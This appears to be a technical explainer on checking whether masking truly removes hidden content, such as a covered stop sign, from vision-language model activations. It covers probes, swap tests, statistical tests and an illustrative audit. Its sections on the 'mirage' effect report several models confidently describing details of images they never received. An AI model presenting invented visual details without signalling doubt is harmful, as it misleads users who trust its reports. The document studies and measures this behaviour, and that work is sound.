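A probe tests for one property at a time. Reconstruction instead tries to recover the whole image from the activations, which may expose hidden content that nobody thought to test for. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust it to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λR(x).

Φ₀ is the recorded activations, and Φ(x) is what the model computes for the candidate image x. R(x) penalises images that look unlike photographs, for example because neighbouring pixels differ too much, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers reconstructed five different images from the same 1,000 activations near the end of a network, so a single reconstruction is only one of the images that fit the activations.

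In a removal check, Φ should include the masking step. If the mask blocks the hidden pixels, changing those pixels in the candidate image doesn't change Φ(x), and only the penalty R affects them. The search can then produce a smooth patch under the mask, but nothing steers it toward a stop sign. If the masking step discards the sign's tokens late in the model, the remaining tokens may still depend on the hidden pixels, and the search may recover some of the sign.

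Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, the decoder, to turn activations back into images. It minimises the average squared error between the original image x and its output f(φ), and the best possible output is

f(φ₀) = E[x | φ = φ₀],

the average of all natural images that could have produced those activations. Trained decoders recovered colours and rough object positions from layers where the search by Mahendran and Vedaldi had lost both.

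However, a decoder also learns what photographs usually look like. In one test, the researchers gave a decoder features computed from grey images, and it still often coloured grass, trees and sky correctly, though it left some people grey and occasionally used a wrong colour. Likewise, a decoder trained on street scenes might draw a red octagon at a covered position because the rest of the image shows a junction, even though no hidden pixel reached the model.

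The model also affects how much a decoder can recover. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared two related families of image encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Encoders trained on image-based tasks kept significantly more of the picture than encoders trained only to match images with text. A blurry reconstruction may therefore show only that the encoder discards detail, so the decoder needs the same positive controls as a probe.

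### Leaked or inferred

Successful decoding doesn't prove a leak. Ferry and colleagues replaced every hidden tile with the same "unknown" marker, so the network never received the tile's colour. Probes could still identify which object the hidden tile belonged to, because the network had inferred it from the visible tiles and encoded it in the activations at the masked position.

The network also used this inferred information. The researchers swapped some of the 64 activations at a masked tile between two boards with different objects. Swapping the 10 to 20 activations that best identified the object was enough to make the network output the tile that belonged to the other object. It took about 40 randomly chosen activations to get the same result.

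The swap test and the context baseline can separate content that leaked through the mask from content inferred from the visible tiles. Changing a hidden tile without changing the marker leaves every activation the same, so the hidden tile cannot be the source. The visible tiles identify the object, so they can explain the probe's success. For a street photograph, the results of the two checks can combine in four ways.

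| Activations when the hidden content changes | Probe compared with context and mask predictors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the same | No better | The model inferred the sign from the scene or the mask |
| Stay the same | Better | The predictors missed a clue, or a caption or prompt revealed the sign |
| Change | Better | Hidden content leaked |
| Change | No better | Something leaked, but nothing shows that it identifies the sign |

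The probe's predictions on matched pairs can confirm a leak. If its prediction consistently changes from "stop" to "yield" when the hidden sign does, across many junctions, the probe is reading hidden content. If it predicts "stop" for both copies, it is relying on the scene.

### When the probe barely beats the baseline

Real results are often close. In an illustrative test with equal numbers of stop and yield signs, the best probe is right for 63% of 1,000 test photographs, and a predictor that receives only the visible scene is right for 62%. The 95% interval around the probe's score is

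63% ± 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,000) = 63% ± 3 points.

The probe is clearly better than chance, but the one-point gap could easily be luck. If the two scores came from separate sets of photographs, the interval around the gap would run from about −3 to +5 points.

Power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, each of the two sets needs about

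n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.63 × 0.37 + 0.62 × 0.38) / 0.01² ≈ 37,000

photographs. Halving the gap would quadruple this number.

Running both predictors on the same photographs reduces the number needed, because photographs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. McNemar's test uses only the photographs that exactly one predictor gets right. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that the test's power rises with the number of items, the size of the gap and how often the two predictors agree. If exactly one predictor is right on 20% of the street photographs, about 16,000 photographs are enough to detect the one-point gap. In 40 comparisons of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that testing both models on the same items reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39).

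These formulas assume the photographs are independent. Ten photographs of one junction share the same road markings, so they provide less evidence than ten photographs of different junctions. Resampling whole junctions when computing the interval accounts for this.

#### From accuracy to bits

The bound used for the mask-only classifier also applies to the probe. For a bet that wins 63% of the time, the uncertainty is

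H(0.63) = −0.63 log₂ 0.63 − 0.37 log₂ 0.37 = 0.951 bits.

When the two signs are equally common, the activations therefore contain at least 1 − 0.951 = 0.049 bits of information about the target property. At 60% accuracy, the lower end of the interval, the minimum is 0.029 bits.

This bound includes everything the model inferred from the junction. The 62% accuracy from the visible scene alone implies that the scene contains at least 0.042 bits about the hidden content. The difference between the two lower bounds would not measure a leak, because either true value may be much higher than its bound.

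### Testing for equivalence

With 1,000 photographs, a small leak would probably not produce a statistically significant difference between the probe and the context predictor. A non-significant difference therefore doesn't show that the probe did no better. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter.

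The researcher first chooses a margin, such as 3 points either way. One test then checks whether the data rule out a difference above +3 points, and another checks whether they rule out a difference below −3 points. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the two scores are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −3 and +3.

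Suppose the probe alone is right on 105 of the 1,000 photographs and the context predictor alone is right on 95. The gap is 1 point, with a 90% interval from −1.3 to 3.3, so the test fails to show equivalence. With the same proportions in 4,000 photographs, the interval would run from −0.2 to 2.2, and the test would show equivalence. The upper limit matters most because a leak can only raise the probe's score. If the probe scores far below the context predictor, it is probably too weak for the comparison to be informative.

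The margin depends on the use. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) used a margin of 3 points to compare two classifiers of gastrointestinal disease, since a doctor would review their answers. A privacy check may need a smaller margin, because an attacker with many photographs of the same sign could combine weak clues from them.

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the margin in advance so that researchers can't choose one that their data happen to satisfy. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) follows this rule in an experiment where researchers swapped a language model's internal states. The final answer changed in 0.5% of the swapped cases and 0.3% of the others. The researchers had not set a margin beforehand, so they did not conclude that the answer was insensitive to the swap.

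Passing an equivalence test shows that this probe gained little from these activations, but it doesn't prove that the information is absent. Another probe might find it by combining positions that the first one treated separately, or by using a pattern that takes far more training data to learn. The information may also be in a form that no practical probe can extract. A swap test gives stronger evidence, because no probe can tell two matched copies apart if their activations are identical.

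### Information the model contains but does not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's answer, and it can miss information that does affect it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both cases in a vision transformer trained to count black shapes in simple images with one to ten shapes each. They used linear probes to measure how well the activations at one position predicted the count. To measure causal effect, they copied activations from one image into the model's run on another and checked whether the answer changed.

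| Activations | Accuracy of the linear probe | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Low to moderate | Can change the count |
| Object tokens, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| Summary token, middle layers | About 90% | None |
| Summary token, final layers | High | Changes the count |

A square appeared in both a one-object image and a two-object image. When the researchers copied the square's middle-layer activations from the two-object image into the run on the one-object image, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, although the square was the same in both. With three or four objects, copying often moved the answer only part of the way toward the other image's count. The model probably used rough information about the total that a linear probe could not read accurately from a single token.

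The study covers one model, 1,000 artificial images and 20 image pairs for the copying experiments. The result for the final layers partly reflects the model's design. The model takes its answer from the summary token, so changes to the object tokens after the last attention step cannot affect the count.

Other models show a similar gap between the information a probe can decode and the information the model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets. A probe's estimates of nesting depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth in the harder versions of the task, but removing that information from the activations did not reduce accuracy. Blocking each closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with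 about one point for blocking a random attention link. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that many of the features a probe relied on were not the ones that most affected a language model's true-or-false answers.

Masking has removed the sign from the activations only if the sign can't be decoded from them. If a probe can identify the covered sign from the wall tokens, the information is still there, even if the model never uses it. An attacker with access to the activations could extract it, and the photograph would not work as a control case that requires the sign to be absent. Whether the model relies on the sign for its answer is a separate question, and answering it requires evidence of a causal effect.

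Copying activations between runs can reveal hidden content that a probe missed. The experimenter runs the model on two masked photographs that differ only in the hidden sign, a stop sign in one and a yield sign in the other, and copies activations from the first run into the second. If the model's answer changes, the activations differ in a way that depends on the hidden content, even if every probe scored at chance. An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that the content was removed, because the model may hold the same information in several places. When Ferry and colleagues edited a single tile's activations in an early layer, the network could restore the original information from the object's other tiles. Editing all of the object's tiles at once had a much larger effect.

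## Using masked inputs to test what a model says it sees

Vision-language models take a picture and a text prompt and answer in words. Masking can help test whether their answers depend on the picture. An experimenter covers a stop sign in the picture, confirms that the activations no longer represent one, and asks the model which sign is there. If the model still answers "a stop sign", the answer came from something other than a representation of the sign, such as the wording of the question.

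A model may also infer a stop sign from the junction, so the experimenter needs two probes. They train one on masked photographs to detect information about the hidden sign. They train the other, the visible-sign probe, on photographs with signs in full view and use it to detect a stop sign the model has inferred.

The probes belong at the image positions rather than the position where the model produces its answer. A model that is about to write "stop sign" has to encode those words somewhere, so a probe there would find a stop sign every time. In many vision-language models, the image tokens come before the question and each token draws only on earlier ones, so the question can't affect the activations at the image positions, although instructions placed before the image can.

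### What goes wrong without the check

Removing the sign's tokens may leave information about the sign in other tokens, so an experimenter who skips the probes could be misled. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, the researchers let the vision encoder process the whole picture, then replaced the tokens on an object with an average token and asked three models to list the objects present. The models named the object in 58% to 83% of cases before the replacement and in 19% to 33% afterwards. Replacing two more rings of tokens around the object lowered this to between 11% and 21%, so the neighbouring tokens had held either traces of the object or clues to it. An experimenter who assumed that the first replacement had removed all information about the object would have counted every answer that still named it as an invention.

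One of the models, InternVL3.5, receives enlarged tiles and a small copy of the whole picture. Replacing the object's tokens in only the tiles or only the small copy lowered the share of objects the model named by 7 to 10 percentage points, while replacing them in both lowered that share by 50 points.

The researchers also built a control set by painting objects out of photographs. They kept an image only if the models identified the object in the original but not in the edited copy, which left 2,248 of 6,403 objects. This filter suits a study of how models locate real objects, but not a test of what a model says it sees, because it discards every case in which a model reports an object that is no longer there.

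### Reports of things that are gone

The opposite mistake is to treat a model's report of hidden content as proof that the content leaked. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited an expected part, such as an aeroplane's engines, out of 118 photographs and checked every edit by eye. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. The models correctly reported the part 93% to 98% of the time on the original photographs, but correctly answered "not visible" only 44% to 75% of the time on the edited ones.

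Guo and colleagues also told the models that an object detector had found nothing. Most models still scored below 75%, and the best scored 82%. The researchers attribute the errors to learned expectations, since aeroplanes almost always have engines. Expectation is a likelier cause of errors this common than traces of the missing part, which an image editor could leave when it receives the original, but the researchers didn't run a swap test. The question also named the part, which may have encouraged the models to report it.

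The gap left by masking can itself lead a model to report something that isn't there. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (2026) compares ways of hiding an object from a vision-language model. When a method weakened the activations for the object's region, the captions often mentioned other plausible objects that weren't in the picture. Making the region's tokens resemble the background avoided this in the examples shown. Although these examples were selected, they are a reason to repeat the stop-sign question with more than one fill.

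### Descriptions of images that were never there

A model can describe a picture in detail without receiving one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and sent them without the images to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these models. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

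The researchers call this the mirage effect. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it did receive.

They also ran four models on six benchmarks with the images removed, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. GPT-5.1 scored 48% on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, compared with 76% when it had the images. Lucky guesses inflate the percentage of accuracy kept. For example, one of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scored 80% with the images would keep 63% of its accuracy by guessing at random.

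Asadi and colleagues then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and the same in 2. They suggest that a model uses patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it has an image, but ignores them when it is told to guess. The comparison covers one model, and the new instruction also asked for a reason, which may have affected the answers. Either way, an experimenter measuring how often a model answers "stop sign" without a picture should leave the prompt unchanged, because inviting the model to guess could make the figure too low.

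### The prompt as a route

The prompt can reveal the answer even when the mask is perfect. Asadi and colleagues measured how much a prompt can reveal by training a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed every image model they tested and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Training on the questions alone is the text equivalent of training a classifier on the masks alone.

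A prompt that is the same for every photograph can't reveal which sign the mask hides, but its wording can still lead the model to report a sign. For example, "What does the stop sign look like?" presupposes a stop sign, and "Which traffic sign is in the picture?" presupposes some sign.

General instructions also affect what models say, in ways that are hard to predict. When Asadi and colleagues told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of the models described missing images 90% to 100% of the time. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave the same instruction to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with blank or wrong images, and the share of answers that treated the image as valid fell from 45% to 31%. An instruction to answer directly, without explanation, raised it to 90%. The two studies used different models and kinds of missing evidence,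 so experimenters should measure how the wording affects the model they are studying.

### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace the mirage effect to the way developers train these models. The usual training loss measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. They prove that the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model overall by exactly

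I(answer; image | question).

The training penalty for ignoring the image equals the information about the answer that the image adds to the question. If most of the answers can be guessed from the questions alone, this penalty is close to zero. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss never penalises a confident answer about one.

To estimate how many questions can be answered from their text alone, the researchers sent 4,751 questions to five models without the images. At least one model answered correctly on 46.1% of them. Much of this could be chance, because each question got five attempts. The figure was 61% on multiple-choice questions, where five independent random guessers would reach 70%, and 86% on yes-or-no questions, where they would reach 97%. The open-ended questions are more informative because guessing rarely works there, and at least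 one model answered 17.5% of them correctly.

The training method, TIDE, has two stages. The first adjusts the layer that connects the vision encoder to the language model, so that each question matches its own image better than other images. The second pairs each training question with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and to decline otherwise.

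TIDE reduced the mirage rate in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models, from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four runs were as follows.

| Input | Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | Answers as if the image were valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, another field | Answers as if the image were valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
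| Wrong image, same field | Answers as if the image were valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

An AI judge produced these figures, and it probably overcounted mirages. On a sample that people also labelled, the judge's estimate was 39%, compared with 25% from the human labels. The last row shows the method's downside, which varied from 3.5% to 25% between runs and reached 44% in one run of another model.

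A covered stop sign is probably a hard case for this training, because the question is about the rest of the photograph. Refusals are also poor evidence that the sign is gone from the model's activations. When Ahmed and colleagues covered the centre of valid images at a setting of 50%, a model trained with only the second stage declined 63% of the time, up from 22% with nothing covered. Such a model may decline to name the sign because it detects the grey square, while its activations still represent a stop sign inferred from the junction.

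The untrained model shows a similar gap between activations and answers. A linear probe distinguished valid images from blank or wrong ones with an AUC of up to 0.83, but the model answered as if the image were valid in 45% of the invalid cases.

### Probing for mirages

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for the same behaviour in models that do receive the image. An answer alone doesn't show whether it depended on the image, so they had the model answer each question with the image and without it. They labelled the response with the image mirage-like if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and non-mirage-like if the model said it couldn't tell without the image. They set other cases aside.

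This rule compares responses but doesn't establish what caused them. A model that reads an X-ray correctly but would have guessed the same answer without it still gets a mirage-like label.

To keep a probe from learning superficial differences between questions, the researchers paraphrased each question four times and looked for pairs of versions with the same image but different labels. They probed two models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct, at every layer of the language model, using the residual stream (the running total passed from layer to layer), the MLP and attention outputs, and the output of each attention head. A third model, GLM-4.6-flash, gave too few non-mirage responses to use.

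A linear probe received the activations from the run with the image. A difference probe received those activations minus the ones from the run without the image. The results below are for the residual stream, after training on pairs.

| Model and benchmark | Linear probe | Difference probe | Classifier given only the response's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 97.4% | 61.9% |
| Ovis, MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 90.8% | 57.7% |
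| Qwen, VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 79.4% | 54.8% |

The linear results suggest that the activations contain something about the label beyond the words of the response. The evidence is modest, because the Ovis pairs for VQA-RAD contained only 98 responses. Ben-Levi and colleagues also averaged the activations over each of three sets of positions and reported the best test score, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. They state that the linear probes beat the word classifier in every case, but on a third benchmark, MedXpertQA, the probe on Ovis's MLP outputs scored 63.3% and the word classifier 66.7%, with just 18 responses in the pairs.

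The 97.4% calls for more caution. Ahmed and colleagues ran the released code and report that, to compute the difference, the model answers once with the image and once without it, and the code processes each conversation with its own answer included. The subtracted activations therefore encode the answer given without the image, which helps determine the label. A probe could score very well just by detecting a reply such as "I can't see an image". Ahmed and colleagues also built a version that uses the same answer in both runs, and it separated valid images from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.93. But their label was the validity of the image, so this doesn't show how much of the 97.4% would remain if both runs used the same answer.

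Ben-Levi and colleagues found no detectable signal in the vision encoder or in the projection layers that pass its output to the language model. For the pairs, their design guarantees this result, because both members of a pair have the same image and the encoder processes it without the question. The encoder's activations are therefore identical within a pair, even though the labels differ. So the null result isn't evidence that the encoder lacks visual information, or that a false image first forms in the language model.

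#### Text alone or a false internal image

The researchers propose that in some mirages the model answers from the text alone, while in others it builds a false image in its activations and answers from that. If so, a single linear probe should do worse on a benchmark that mixes the two kinds. The probes did best on VQA-RAD, where an AI annotator judged that 98% of the mirage-like cases had questions people couldn't answer without the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA.

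If that judgement separated the two kinds, training probes on each group of questions should have improved their accuracy, but accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. The researchers respond that a question may depend on the image for people but not for a model, so they measured how much the question alone changed the log-probability that Ovis gave to the correct answer. The average change was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA.

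These figures fit the proposal, but VQA-RAD also differs from the other two in subject matter and answer format, which could make its labels easier to predict. No experiment located a false image in the activations or changed one to see whether the answer changed. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the split a hypothesis, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

A more direct test would cover a stop sign so that the model receives only a plain grey picture. The experimenter asks which sign is in the picture and applies the visible-sign probe at the positions after the question. If the probe detects a stop sign, the experimenter edits the activations to remove it. If the answer then changes, but doesn't change after a random edit of the same size, that would support the idea that the model formed a false internal image. If the probe detects nothing, that makes it more likely that the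 model answered from the text alone, although a false image might take a different form from a real one.

### A complete audit of the covered sign

In the following audit, an experimenter runs every check on one model. The numbers are illustrative. The experimenter has 10,000 photographs of different junctions, half with a stop sign and half with a yield sign, and keeps 4,000 for the final tests. They cover each sign with a grey square of the same size, and the two types of sign appear equally often at each position.

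1. *Swap test.* Changing the sign under the mask changes the activations by up to 3.7, although repeated runs of the same copy are identical. The difference starts in the small copy of the photograph, which the program makes from the unmasked file. After the experimenter moves the masking to the start, the difference is zero at every layer.
2. *Mask-only classifier.* It scores 50.6%, which is within the range of chance for 4,000 masks.
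3. *Context baseline.* As in the earlier examples, the stop line alone allows 80% accuracy.
4. *Retraining.* A new classifier trained on the masked photographs scores 83%. Since the swap test has ruled out the hidden pixels and the masks alone give almost nothing away, the scene probably contains clues besides the line. The context baseline rises to 83%.
5. *Probes.* The best probe trained on masked photographs scores 83.4%, about the same as the baseline. The visible-sign probe finds a stop sign in 47% of the masked photographs.
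6. *Report.* Asked "Which traffic sign is in the picture?", the model answers "a stop sign" for 52% of the photographs.

The mask blocks the hidden pixels, but the model represents a stop sign in almost half of these photographs, so they can't serve as the control.

The experimenter now covers the sign, the stop line and the junction with one large rectangle, in the same place in every photograph, and repeats all the checks.

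| Check | Square over the sign | Rectangle over sign and junction |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the swap test | 0 after the repair | 0 |
| Mask-only classifier | 50.6% | 50% |
| Best guess from the stop line | 80% | 50% |
| Retrained classifier | 83% | 50.9% |
| Probe trained on masked photographs | 83.4% | 50.8% |
| Photographs in which the visible-sign probe finds a stop sign | 47% | 1% |
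| "Which traffic sign is in the picture?" | 52% answer "a stop sign" | 41% answer "a stop sign" |
| "Describe the picture." | 44% mention a stop sign | 2% mention a stop sign |

The positive controls succeed. When 5% of the original sign is mixed into the grey, the retrained classifier scores 70% and the probe scores 66%. The visible-sign probe detects 97% of uncovered stop signs, and its 1% detection rate on masked photographs matches its false-alarm rate on roads without signs. The 90% interval for the masked-photograph probe's score is 49.5% to 52.1%, below the 53% limit that the experimenter set in advance.

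The model nevertheless reports a stop sign in 41% of the photographs when the question presupposes a sign. The rate is the same whether the rectangle hides a stop sign or a yield sign, and the model gives the same answer for a plain grey picture 43% of the time. It almost never reports a stop sign when given a neutral request for a description. The leading question is therefore the likely cause. The probes tested only the image positions, so the model may still form a false representation of a stop sign after it processes the question.

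### What each result licenses

In the table below, "decodable" means that a probe detects a stop sign at the image positions of the masked photograph, whether the model inferred the sign or the mask failed to hide it. "Not decodable" means that no probe detects one, assuming the probes passed their positive controls.

| Decodable? | Reported? | What the experimenter may conclude | What remains open |
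|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The report agrees with the activations, and the photograph can't serve as a control | Whether the sign leaked (swap test), and whether the representation caused the report (editing the activations) |
| Yes | No | The masking didn't remove the sign, and the answer leaves out something the activations contain | Whether the model doesn't use the information, or declined because of the mask or the prompt |
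| No | Yes | Something other than a detectable stop sign at the image positions probably caused the report | Whether the cause was the prompt, the gap or a false image formed after the question |
| No | No | The result is what successful removal should produce | Whether a stronger probe would find the sign, since the missing report adds little |

If the experimenter never ran the probes, only the "Reported?" column is available, and neither answer in it shows whether the masking worked.

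### When only the outputs are available

Many companies offer their models only through a service that returns text, so an experimenter can't inspect the activations but can still check the input. If the masking happens before the upload, the swap test needs only the files. The copy with a stop sign and the copy with a yield sign should be identical after masking, and the experimenter should send both with the same file name and prompt. The mask-only and retraining checks also need only the files. If they find no information about the hidden sign, that is evidence that the activations contain none either, since processing can't add it.

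If the service does the masking itself, the experimenter has to compare answers instead. They can upload many matched pairs of images and count how often the model answers "a stop sign" for each version. A reliable difference in these rates shows that the hidden content affects the answers. Equal rates are weak evidence of removal, since the activations may differ without changing any answer.

An experimenter can find out what causes a report by keeping the question fixed and changing the picture. Asadi and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the image, because answers that don't change when the image is removed can't depend on it. For the stop sign, useful comparisons are the masked photograph, a plain grey picture, no picture and a masked road that never had a sign. Each version needs many runs, because even with 400 answers per version and rates near 40%, the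 95% confidence interval around a difference is about seven percentage points either way.

The experimenter can also keep the picture fixed and change the question, for example from "Is there a stop sign?" to "Is there a yield sign?" If the model answers yes to both about the same grey square, the wording is probably producing the answers. All runs should use the same interface. Asadi and colleagues found that models noticed a missing image more often in the companies' chat apps than through their APIs, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt largely removed this difference.

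If the model answers "a stop sign" for masked junctions but not for grey pictures or empty roads, the visible scene must contribute to the answer. The model may have represented a stop sign under the mask, or it may have recognised a junction and named the sign that usually stands at one. Both would produce the same text, so telling them apart requires examining the activations.
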